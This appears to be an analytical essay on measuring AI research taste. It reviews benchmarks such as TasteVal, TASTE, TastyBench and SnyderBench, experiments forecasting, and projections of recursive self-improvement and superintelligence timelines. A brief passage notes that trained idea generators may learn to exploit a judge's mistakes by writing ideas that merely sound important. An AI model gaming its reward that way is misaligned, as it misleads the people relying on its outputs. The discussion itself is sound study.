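The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031). Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the end of their fitted curve at the floor, so this projection assumes that forecasts will eventually reach it. A written description may not contain enough information for any forecaster to get that close.

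### Comparing the two trends

The compute multiplier rose about eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than a year apart. At its average rate of decline, the forecast error would have fallen by less than 0.05 in that time. Forecasting therefore seems to be improving far more slowly than the ability to direct experiments.

But the two scales are hard to compare, since the multiplier has no upper limit and the error can't fall below the noise floor. Another way to measure progress in forecasting is to divide the part of the gap that models have closed by the part that remains. This ratio is about 1 now and would be 9 once they close 90% of the gap. If that takes until October 2030, the ratio doubles about every 15 months, a rate similar to that of the final scores in TasteVal. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the apparent difference in speed depends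 heavily on the choice of scale.

A model with mediocre forecasts can still direct research well, because the Researcher sees each result before choosing the next experiment, so one wrong forecast doesn't ruin a run. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt. A forecaster that ranks every idea correctly but overestimates every gain also has a higher scaled error, though overestimating the gains this way wouldn't stop a Researcher from choosing well.

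The choice of experiments could also make the models' forecasts look worse than they are. A Researcher who forecasts well can skip experiments with predictable results. Those experiments never get a score, so they can't appear in the prediction test. For example, suppose an expert runs 40 one-hour experiments to reach a certain result, and a model could have predicted 20 of them. The model skips those 20, reaches the same result in half the time and gets a compute multiplier of 2. A test based on its run would contain only the 20 experiments it couldn't predict. If skipping were the model's only advantage, a multiplier of 2.3 would require it to skip experiments that used about 57% of the expert's compute.

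The most important missing evidence is how well human experts would do on the same test. If their average error were 0.5, the best models would be better than the experts at both forecasting and directing experiments. If it were 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 would direct experiments better than the experts despite making worse forecasts, and a forecasting test would mislead us about its taste. Both numbers are hypothetical, and we can't infer which is closer to the truth from the models' distance from the noise floor.

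### General ability as a common cause

Skill at forecasting experiments and skill at directing them could be correlated across models even if improving one doesn't improve the other. Each generation of models is better at most things, so almost any two abilities will rise together, especially in a comparison of only a few models. Similarly, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age.

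General ability closely tracks the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability. Two straight lines, with a break at GPT-5.2, explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, which leaves little for differences in forecasting to explain separately. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a single smooth curve to the forecast errors, so their fit can't show whether forecasting also began improving faster at that point.

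General ability doesn't improve every part of taste equally, though. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on which of two safety proposals was better in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, has a compute multiplier of 1.72 on TasteVal. Judging a written proposal may be harder for models than improving a solution when they can see the results.

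Giving the same model more or less help with forecasting provides better evidence of cause and effect. Foster and colleagues did this by comparing agents that chose candidates by forecast with agents that chose at random. The forecasts saved compute, but the agents wrote programs for a search procedure, whereas a TasteVal Researcher plans a whole series of experiments. Another useful test would be whether a single model gets better results in the runs where it forecasts more accurately.

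### What models do with more time to think

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the reasoning effort of one model, Claude Opus 5. On the full set of tasks, its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

In another version, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but cost 53% more. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

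In these longer runs, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result. It also listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. It cancelled an average of 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 at ordinary maximum effort. Writing down a prediction can help a Researcher decide when to cancel. If it expects the training error to reach 3.4 by the halfway point and the error is still 3.9, it has a reason to stop and save the remaining compute.

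This is the closest TasteVal comes to showing that prediction helps research, but it is weak evidence that prediction caused the gain. The model also searched the literature much more widely in these runs, and the extra thinking could have improved its ideas directly. Nobody tested the effect of adding predictions alone.

### Where the experts were better

The strongest experts were more careful about noise. In their first experiment, they measured how much the score varied between identical runs. Later, they ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

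This matters because the best of several useless changes, each tried once, can look like a real gain (the optimizer's curse). A researcher who adopts it may then build several more experiments on an improvement that doesn't exist.

The experts also found it easier to abandon an idea partway through. They usually tested one change per experiment, while Claude Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled it except because of a bug. In the best expert attempts, the experts cancelled 5.4 experiments on average, compared with 0.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts monitored the work more closely, too. TasteVal has a separate AI assistant that answers questions about the Coder's progress, and the median expert asked it 28 questions. The models never used it in about a third of their runs, and asked a median of four questions in the rest.

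Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline overall despite being careless about noise, so a high score on these tasks doesn't require handling noise well. One reason may be that Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their low-noise scoring. The same carelessness could do more harm in a laboratory where each run is expensive and differences between methods are small.

### No invented methods

To see how original the models' work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. It could search the web and take up to 100 steps to check each one. The four classes were:

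- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published components, each used more or less as published.
- Modified: at least one published component with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was classed as Invented. Claude Fable 5 also found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. The classifier's standard may have been too high, but an incomplete literature search is an unlikely explanation, since missing an earlier paper would make an idea seem more original.

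Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs above 0.5. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the experts invented nothing either. On these tasks, a researcher can apparently beat good experts by choosing and combining known methods well.

The AI company Prime Intellect found something similar when it had agents without internet access try to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results.

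Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees TasteVal as a sign that AI systems are acquiring the creative intuition scientists associate with good taste. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems will be able to build their own successors in 2027. The compute multipliers support his view that models are getting better at AI research, but the novelty labels give little support to his claim about creative intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves warn that progress could slow if further gains require new ideas.

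The lack of invention also matters for forecasting, because when an experiment combines published methods, the forecaster may have read how each one performed. Neither compute multipliers nor forecast errors show how well the models would do with a method that has no close precedent.

### Hiding the score

In most TasteVal runs, the Researcher knows how the Coder will score a submission and can check its progress on validation data. Real research often has no such measure. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that withhold the scoring function, the validation data and the validation scores, so the Researcher knows only that a hidden score exists.

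When the score was hidden, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5 on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

Without a score, the Researcher has to decide what to measure before it can predict anything. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Claude Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

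## Can a forecasting score be used as the taste parameter?

A forecasting score can't yet serve as the taste parameter. A modeller would have to convert the score into a gain from choosing better experiments and compare that gain with the median researcher's. They would also have to assume that the result carries over from small test problems to frontier training runs, and work out how fast it improves with effective compute. The comparison with the median researcher is the weakest step, because experts did no better than chance on the main test of machine learning ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by measuring taste in compute. Their number can be used in a takeoff model, but the model's output then depends on several strong assumptions.

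### From a score to a multiple of the median researcher

The selection model converts pairwise accuracy into an expected gain if the test pairs resemble the choices a laboratory faces. Wen and colleagues paired ideas only if they came from the same paper, and dropped ties and any pair with results on fewer than three benchmarks. A laboratory also has to choose between ideas that no paper would compare, such as a new data filter and a new optimizer.

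Suppose the conversion works anyway, and that a laboratory picks each run from ten ideas, half of which help, and discards the failures. At 64.4% accuracy, the score of Wen and colleagues' system against experts, each run brings an average of 0.80 standard deviations of progress. The AI Futures Model requires a comparison with the median researcher choosing from the same ideas, and the result depends heavily on how accurate that researcher is.

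| Median researcher's accuracy | System's progress as a multiple of the researcher's (10 ideas) | The same with 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The experts' majority vote was no better than chance, but it covered only 45 pairs, so individual experts could easily have a true accuracy of 55%, and even 60% is possible if they share most of their mistakes. The same forecasting score is therefore compatible with a taste of 1.2, which is better than about two thirds of colleagues in the AI Futures Model, or of 2.9, which is better than 99% of them. The table also treats the system's 64.4% as exact, although it comes from the same 45 pairs.

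### The missing human scale

The AI Futures Model places an AI by how many standard deviations it stands above the median researcher. For a forecasting test, that would be:

position = (model's accuracy − median researcher's accuracy) ÷ standard deviation of researchers' accuracy

If every researcher is guessing, their true accuracies are the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Even if researchers do slightly better than guessing, the formula isn't much use unless someone also measures how widely their true accuracy varies. Suppose the median expert's true accuracy is 52%. If experts typically differ from one another by 3 percentage points, a system at 64.4% is about 4 standard deviations above the median, which the model would convert to a taste of 5.7. If they differ by 10 points, the system is 1.2 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 1.7.

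The experts' results can't show which is closer. Each expert judged about nine pairs, so luck alone would spread their scores by about 17 percentage points. Measuring one person's accuracy to within 5 points would take about 385 pairs, or 58 hours at the 9.1 minutes the experts spent on each judgement. The experts had published between 2 and 90 papers each, so a longer test could at least check whether the more experienced ones forecast better.

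Wen and colleagues also report a higher human score, 60%, which they describe as a ceiling. For each of five topics, they picked the expert who did best on that topic's pairs and counted only that expert's answers to the same pairs, which inflates the score. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69%. The real experts agreed with each other more than random guessers would, which lowers that figure somewhat, but 60% is still no evidence of skill.

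Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time; they would have agreed about 69% of the time if they had guessed independently. They seem to have shared some idea of what a promising method looks like, but it didn't help them on these pairs.

Experts beat chance on BrainBench, a test using neuroscience abstracts, so human performance could provide a scale for some forecasting tests. But each expert answered only nine questions, too few to measure individual skill. Anthropic's TASTE test also compares models with people, but it measures how well they match experts' opinions of research proposals, not how well they forecast results.

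### Have models already shown a PhD student's taste?

In his comments on the AI Futures Model, Thomas Kwa wrote that somebody really needed to run experiments on research taste. He thought they were already possible and said that he and David Rein were thinking about them.

One reader replied that some arguably existed, citing the study by Wen and colleagues and two others that compared research ideas from language models with ideas from people. The reader took these to mean that, at least in machine learning, models from about a year earlier already had roughly the taste of a PhD student at a top institution, if not better, when given reasonable fine-tuning or supporting software.

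The reply is right that the system did at least as well as qualified people. Wen and colleagues recruited experts, 68% of whom had published on the topic they judged. But a test on which experts score at chance can't distinguish a strong PhD student from a weak one, so it can't show that a model has reached the level of either.

TasteVal gives a further reason for doubt, because the best experts matched the results of o3 and GPT-5, both models from 2025, with only about a tenth of the compute. An ordinary PhD student would presumably do worse than the best expert on each task, and nobody has tried the fine-tuned forecaster on TasteVal. But the AI Futures Model puts a one-in-a-thousand researcher's taste at only 3.7 times the median, so the choice of experts is unlikely to explain a gap of about ten times.

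*TastyBench*, the benchmark presented in *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, also tests whether models can predict which approaches will succeed before anyone tries them. It measures success by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to a paper's total citations over time, and uses 200 papers from early 2024. The argument for this measure is that it favours methods other researchers can quickly put to use, and it requires no expert judges. But citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how crowded the field is. A paper that gains ten citations a month hasn't necessarily saved other researchers twice as much compute as one that gains five.

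### Turning a level into a rate

For a takeoff model, the most important fact about taste is how much it improves each time effective compute doubles. Some errors in measuring the level of taste don't affect this rate. Suppose a test overstates every AI model's taste on a frontier project by a factor of three. A model with a true taste of 1 would score 3, and a later model with a true taste of 2 would score 6, so the measured improvement would still be correct.

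Rates calculated from pairwise accuracy don't have this protection. Suppose one forecaster is right on 60% of pairs from a broad mixture of ideas and a later forecaster is right on 77%. In the selection model, the gain from choosing the top-ranked idea is 2.4 times as large for the later forecaster. On a shortlist whose ideas differ half as much, they would be right on 55% and 66% of pairs, and the later forecaster's gain would be 3.1 times as large. The estimated rate of improvement therefore depends on the list of ideas, even when the forecasters are the same.

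It also changes with how researchers prepare the models. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the same data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 51.4%, so neither showed clear skill under the strict rule. After fine-tuning, they scored 53.7% and 77.0%. With ten ideas to choose from, half of them good, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would make about 2.4 times as much progress per run as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. A modeller who used the scores from before fine-tuning could conclude that taste had barely improved between the two models, while one who used the later scores could conclude that it had more than doubled.

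GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data also ended in September 2021, almost three years before GPT-4.1's. Wen and colleagues suspect that newer knowledge of AI research explains part of the difference. If so, the improvement isn't all due to greater effective compute, and a rate calculated from the full improvement would be too high.

### Why TasteVal measures compute

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the compute multiplier partly so that forecasters could use it directly. They also wanted to be able to keep old scores the same when new models arrive and extend the scale beyond human level by adding a stronger reference model.

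They considered using a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete. This would measure whether a model finished a task but not how much compute it needed, and it would require human results across the whole scale. They also rejected the ability score that examiners calculate from answers to questions of varying difficulty. That score isn't measured in units of compute, and in its usual form every new result changes the earlier ones.

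The compute multiplier closely matches the AI Futures Model's definition of taste, since doubling either one halves the time needed to reach a given result on the same chips. Doubling the number of chips would save less time in the model, because running more experiments in parallel has diminishing returns. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier measured in parallel compute would probably grow faster than theirs.

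Measuring taste in compute also means we don't need a human scale to estimate the rate. If a model's multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1, its taste has doubled, regardless of the median researcher's taste or how much researchers differ.

The match is close because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project supported the design of TasteVal. The test therefore measures the quantity their model uses, but it isn't independent evidence that the model's structure is correct.

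### Putting TasteVal's slope into the AI Futures Model

On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Model assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so Jaffe and Sherburn could use index points in place of doublings of effective compute. They replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of about 8 points per doubling of taste with their own and ran 10,000 simulations.

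| | Kokotajlo's estimate | TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The substitution rests on these assumptions:

- For each point on the index, taste improves by the same percentage in frontier research as on TasteVal's tasks.
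- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues throughout the forecast.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the part it does.
- The other parameters follow the ranges Kokotajlo chose in August 2026.

Kokotajlo's median slope gives about 0.38 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, and TasteVal's would give about 0.66. If β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, stays at 0.315, each doubling of taste would take 30% less time than the last with TasteVal's slope, compared with 11% less with Kokotajlo's.

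But the measured slope is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original estimate. TasteVal is therefore some evidence that he set the slope too low, but it doesn't rule out his estimate.

The assumption that the recent rate will continue matters even more. At the pre-GPT-5.2 rate of one doubling every 15.7 points, and with β unchanged, each doubling of taste would take about 50% longer than the last, so the loop would slow down. The faster rate is based on about three doublings of the multiplier, all within a year, and the simulations extrapolate it to superintelligence.

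The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out could also cancel most of the change. Suppose taste is the product of two skills, directing experiments and choosing problems, weighted equally on a logarithmic scale. If the first doubles every 4.6 points and the second improves at the older rate of 15.7 points per doubling, taste as a whole doubles about every 7.1 points, which is close to what Kokotajlo assumed. The 4.6-point rate would apply to taste as a whole only if the calculation left out choosing problems.

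Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, and the results are a little evidence that the rate also applies to less tidy research. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose 8-fold with the score visible and about 9.5-fold with it hidden. Four tasks and two models are too few to establish a rate, but the result doesn't suggest that progress is slower when the goal is vague.

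The hidden-score tasks still used a single chip. On a METR checklist of 16 features that make real work messy, Jaffe and Sherburn gave their ordinary tasks an average of 7.5, about twice the average for METR's original tasks. They assigned these scores themselves, and say the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. For instance, no task requires working with other agents in real time, and scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. They call the results of the substitution "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

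### The same slope in an economic model

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their slope into a model of when AI could speed up algorithmic progress on its own, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. The process sustains itself only if research effort grows by at least 0.154 in logarithmic terms, or about 17%, for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 0.09, well below that. They count only the extra research work that better AI gets out of each unit of computing, and leave taste for later work.

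Better taste adds to this by making each experiment more productive. One doubling every 4.6 points gives:

growth in effective experiment compute = ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per index point

A laboratory gets this benefit only on the share of its research budget that pays for experiments directed by AI. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that AI directs all experiments, that no research spending goes to people, and that the original model doesn't already include taste in the quality of its AI researchers. They keep Cunningham and colleagues' other estimates and modelling assumptions, and again assume that TasteVal's rate applies to frontier research.

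Under these assumptions, progress sustains itself if γ, the return to researcher quality, is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so the condition holds for most of their range. It also holds for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers, probably because a laboratory that spent everything on experiments would reach 0.151 through taste alone, just below the threshold.

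The uncertainty in TasteVal's slope also makes the contribution from taste uncertain. The contribution falls to 0.079, about half the threshold, at the slow end of the slope's 95% interval and rises to 0.224 at the fast end.

Full automation matters at least as much. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for γ. Once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range. The calculation therefore applies to a laboratory that has already fully automated its research, and is little evidence of whether a laboratory with many human researchers would see the same acceleration.

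### Why a forecasting score wouldn't fit

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a forecasting score, from their test of predicting TasteVal results, but they didn't put it into either model. The models require the number of index points it takes to double taste. A drop in forecast error from 0.46 to 0.41 doesn't show how much faster research would go. To find out, somebody would have to measure how much compute researchers save when they use the better forecasts.

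Forecasting also can't get better than perfect, while the AI Futures Model lets taste grow far beyond the human range. Suppose again that half of all ideas help and that their values follow a bell curve. A perfect forecaster choosing from ten ideas makes 3.9 times as much progress per run as someone choosing at random. With a hundred ideas it makes 6.3 times as much, and with a million ideas only about 12 times. The model's superintelligent AI researcher has 51 times the taste of the median researcher. Perfect forecasts alone couldn't produce that advantage under these conditions, even if the median researcher chose at random. The AI would also need better ideas, or a field in which a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest.

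Forecasting accuracy has an upper limit, so a curve fitted to it and extended into the future would flatten as it neared that limit. If a modeller used accuracy as the taste parameter, projected taste would level off too, whether or not the AI's ideas were still improving.

### Inferring taste from the pace of progress

The developers of the AI Futures Model have since tried to estimate taste from the speed of research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI perhaps responsible for 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

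They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the median case, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for matching the best human researchers was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of taste puts that milestone in July or September 2027. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

This method requires no test of taste, but it depends on the model to separate taste from everything else that speeds up research. If coding agents caused more of the acceleration than the model allows, the simulations that passed the filter would overestimate AI's taste. Those simulations were also unusual, since such a speed-up was unlikely under the August forecasts. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model that might explain the surprise and reached no strong conclusion.

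Their estimate of current taste is much lower than the TasteVal results imply if taken literally. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead took early TasteVal results in August to mean that Claude Opus 5 was level with human experts on verifiable tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 2.3 times the compute efficiency of the best expert on each task. The low estimate and the TasteVal results could both be right, because taste in the AI Futures Model includes setting directions for a whole laboratory, while TasteVal's tasks have a fixed goal and quick feedback. But a modeller who took the level of taste from TasteVal, as well as the slope, would start the simulations with more than twice the taste that the pace of progress implies.

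## What does forecasting accuracy leave out?

Researchers run an experiment because the result might change what they do next, but forecasting tests give equal credit for predicting results that would change a decision and results that wouldn't. These tests also don't measure how well someone comes up with ideas, chooses problems, designs experiments or learns from the results. Researchers have begun to measure some of these skills, mostly by using expert opinion or citations as the standard, because a research proposal has no measured result to check against.

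### Which experiments are worth running

Suppose a laboratory can adopt a new training method that gains 10 units of progress if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. The laboratory thinks the method will work with probability p. Without a test, adopting it is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, so the laboratory adopts it if p is above 50% and otherwise does nothing. With a decisive test, it adopts the method only if it works, which is worth 10p on average. The value of information is the difference:

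value of the test = 10 × (p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller)

At 50% confidence, the test is worth 5 units. At 95% it is worth only 0.5, because the laboratory would adopt the method without the test and be right 19 times out of 20. If the test costs 1 unit, the laboratory should run it only when its confidence is between 10% and 90%.

Suppose adopting a method gains a laboratory 10 units if it works and loses 10 if it fails, and a test that would settle the question costs 1. The test is then most valuable when its result is hardest to predict. A forecaster that correctly gives a 50% chance will be right no more often than a coin toss, but it has identified an experiment worth running. An overconfident forecaster can lead the laboratory to skip a worthwhile test. If it gives a 95% chance when the true chance is 70%, it will advise adopting the method without testing, for an average gain of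 4. Testing first would have brought an average gain of 6, after subtracting the cost of the test.

An unpredictable result isn't always valuable. Nobody can predict which of two random seeds will give a slightly lower error, but knowing the answer wouldn't change what the laboratory does. The value of a test also depends on the stakes. If a method gains the laboratory 10 units when it works and loses 1 when it fails, the laboratory should adopt it at a 50% chance of success even without a test, and the test is worth only 0.5 units. The test is worth most, about 0.9 units, when the method has a 9% chance of working, because adopting and rejecting it then have the same expected value. A forecaster who predicted failure would be right 91% of the time, yet the test would be worth more than at 50%.

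A forecasting test could measure skill at choosing informative experiments. Researchers could hide the results of 100 past experiments, let a forecaster choose ten to reveal, and then ask it which methods to adopt. Its score would be the total gain from those methods. A forecaster that revealed results it could already predict would do badly, however accurate its predictions were.

### Producing ideas worth comparing

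On average, a perfect forecaster choosing from ten of its own ideas gets one that is 1.54 standard deviations better than its average idea. If a colleague's average idea is 2 standard deviations better than the forecaster's, the colleague will do better on average even when choosing at random. Forecasting tests can't detect this difference in the quality of their ideas, because everyone judges the same ideas. Even in TasteVal, where researchers propose their own experiments, no one invented a method.

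In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Scientific Judge, to judge ideas and another, Scientific Thinker, to produce them. Scientific Thinker reads a paper's title and abstract and writes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a set of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71.

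After training, Scientific Thinker's ideas usually beat the original model's, but this comparison also relies on judgements of written ideas, not on experiments or citations. Like the proposers that learned to exploit a forecaster's mistakes, Scientific Thinker may partly have learned to write ideas that sound important.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares the research directions models choose with those human researchers chose. The reference for each area is the set of papers released in 2026, which for automated research contains 1,136 papers. Weak papers count as much as strong ones, because even a weak paper shows a direction somebody chose to pursue. The benchmark therefore measures how closely a model's choices resemble the field's, and a model that found a better direction than anyone else would get no credit for it. AI also helped write some of the papers, so the human reference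 may partly reflect models' taste.

A reader of *TastyBench*, the test that ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, suggested something similar. A model would read a summary of a field as of the model's knowledge cut-off and propose about five research topics for a judge to compare with what the field published next. The developers liked the idea but pointed out that it treats the direction research took as the best one.

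### Choosing problems

Choosing a problem is harder to test than choosing an experiment, because solutions to different problems can rarely be compared on the same scale. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this difficulty by fixing the problem in advance. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tried to measure problem choice directly in political science, with a test they call SnyderBench.

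In one study, 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each wrote 15 research proposals on cause and effect in American politics after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which would teach more about an important question and, separately, which had the more convincing design.

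Most models, including most of the recent ones, lost on the importance of their questions, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful target at all, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. If the graders had only been guessing, the models would have won about half the time, so some shared preference must explain the result, though it may belong mainly to the AI graders.

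Baig and colleagues had the same problem when they built TASTE, a test of judgement about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the test's proposals from questions that might have motivated 93 proposals by human researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. The raters agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time at first, 68% of the time for confident judgements after a discussion, and an estimated 77% of the time on the final 92 pairs.

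The reasons researchers disagreed show that a forecasting test could cover only part of this judgement. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle many of these. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and no experiment could show who was right. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

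Claude Fable 5's score of 60% was the best in August 2026, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from a misplaced focus on the question, which is easier to fix than poor judgement.

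The human score also reflects discussion between researchers. One reader objected that the models had no such discussion, and that without it people agreed no more often than they would by chance. Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

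The labels also limit how high a model can score. Each label comes from one researcher. If researchers share a standard but make independent mistakes in applying it, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. A model that applied the standard perfectly would then score only about 87%.

Checking whether the standard is right would require doing the research. The human proposals that inspired the test allow for four months of work and $15,000 of compute a month. On that scale, carrying out all 50 proposals in TASTE would take at least 200 months of researchers' time and up to $3 million of compute. Somebody would then have to decide which results mattered more, and the disagreement about values would come up again.

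### Citations as the right answer

Citations are easier to collect than expert ratings, and thousands of researchers contribute to them. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the expected number of citations it will receive over all future years. They measure a model's judgement by how often it picks the more cited of two papers, and its ability to produce ideas by the expected impact of the ideas it proposes. For training, they built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching the two papers in each pair by field and date.

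The best specially trained model, with 30 billion parameters, picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of pairs, counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the papers was swapped. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. But in *TastyBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly at ranking 38 papers on reinforcement learning, even when the prompt described gaining citations quickly as the only goal.

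The models had different information in the two studies. Tong and colleagues let them read titles and abstracts, which usually include the main results. *TastyBench* gave them a paragraph about each paper's core idea, with the results removed. The papers in *TastyBench* were also harder to tell apart, since all 38 were about the same narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, while Tong and colleagues used pairs with a clear gap in citations. Models may therefore be good at recognising an important finding but poor at telling in advance which project will produce one. The studies also used different generations of models, which could explain some of the difference in results.

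When *TastyBench* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full introduction and methods of each paper, the correlation between the model's ranking and the real one reached 0.525. Those sections often discuss the results, so *TastyBench* treats this score as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste. The study didn't test any people, though, and it says it can't conclude that models are worse than human researchers.

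Neither test shows that a laboratory should have chosen the work that became highly cited. Matching papers by field removes some of the advantage of working in a crowded area, but not the advantage of a fashionable topic. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the trained judge correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data. Its reasons included the lasting importance of optimisation, but also "citation momentum". A paper showing that a popular method fails could get few citations and still save other laboratories months of work.

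Scoring forecasts against measured outcomes avoids relying on fashion or expert opinion, but it works only for questions that somebody has already asked. A forecasting test could cover part of problem choice by asking what would follow from solving a problem, such as how much compute a perfect filter for training data would save. Researchers could check the answers for problems that someone later solved, but problems nobody took up have no outcomes to check, and failed projects are seldom published. *TastyBench* has this gap too, since it includes only published papers whose experiments succeeded.

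### Designing an experiment that gives a clear answer

A test's value depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the test of the new training method is right only 80% of the time. If the laboratory is 50% confident in the method beforehand, the test's value falls from 5 to 3. At 95% confidence the test is worth nothing, because the laboratory would still be 83% confident after a negative result and would adopt the method anyway.

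An experiment can also give a reliable result that answers the wrong question. Suppose the researcher choosing multilingual training data filters spam out of the Zulu text, repeats the remaining text more often, and finds that the Zulu error falls. The filter may have helped, or the repetition, or both. A forecaster who predicted the fall would get full marks, although the result doesn't show which change to keep. Testing the filter alone would separate the explanations, provided its effect is larger than the chance differences between runs.

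Researchers could extend a forecasting test to cover this by asking for a separate prediction under each explanation. Using the filter alone might lower the error by 0.05 if the filter is responsible, and leave it unchanged if the repetition is responsible. One run would probably distinguish the two explanations if chance differences were about 0.01, but not if they were 0.05. A forecaster could then choose among several designs and be scored on how well the chosen experiment identified the true explanation. The examiners would have to know that explanation beforehand, for example by creating the effect themselves.

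SnyderBench gives some evidence that models have become good at designing studies. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons. Early models' designs often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. Since January 2026, graders have judged the designs of almost all new OpenAI and Anthropic models more convincing than Snyder's. These designs use natural experiments, in which an outside event affects some people and not others almost at random.

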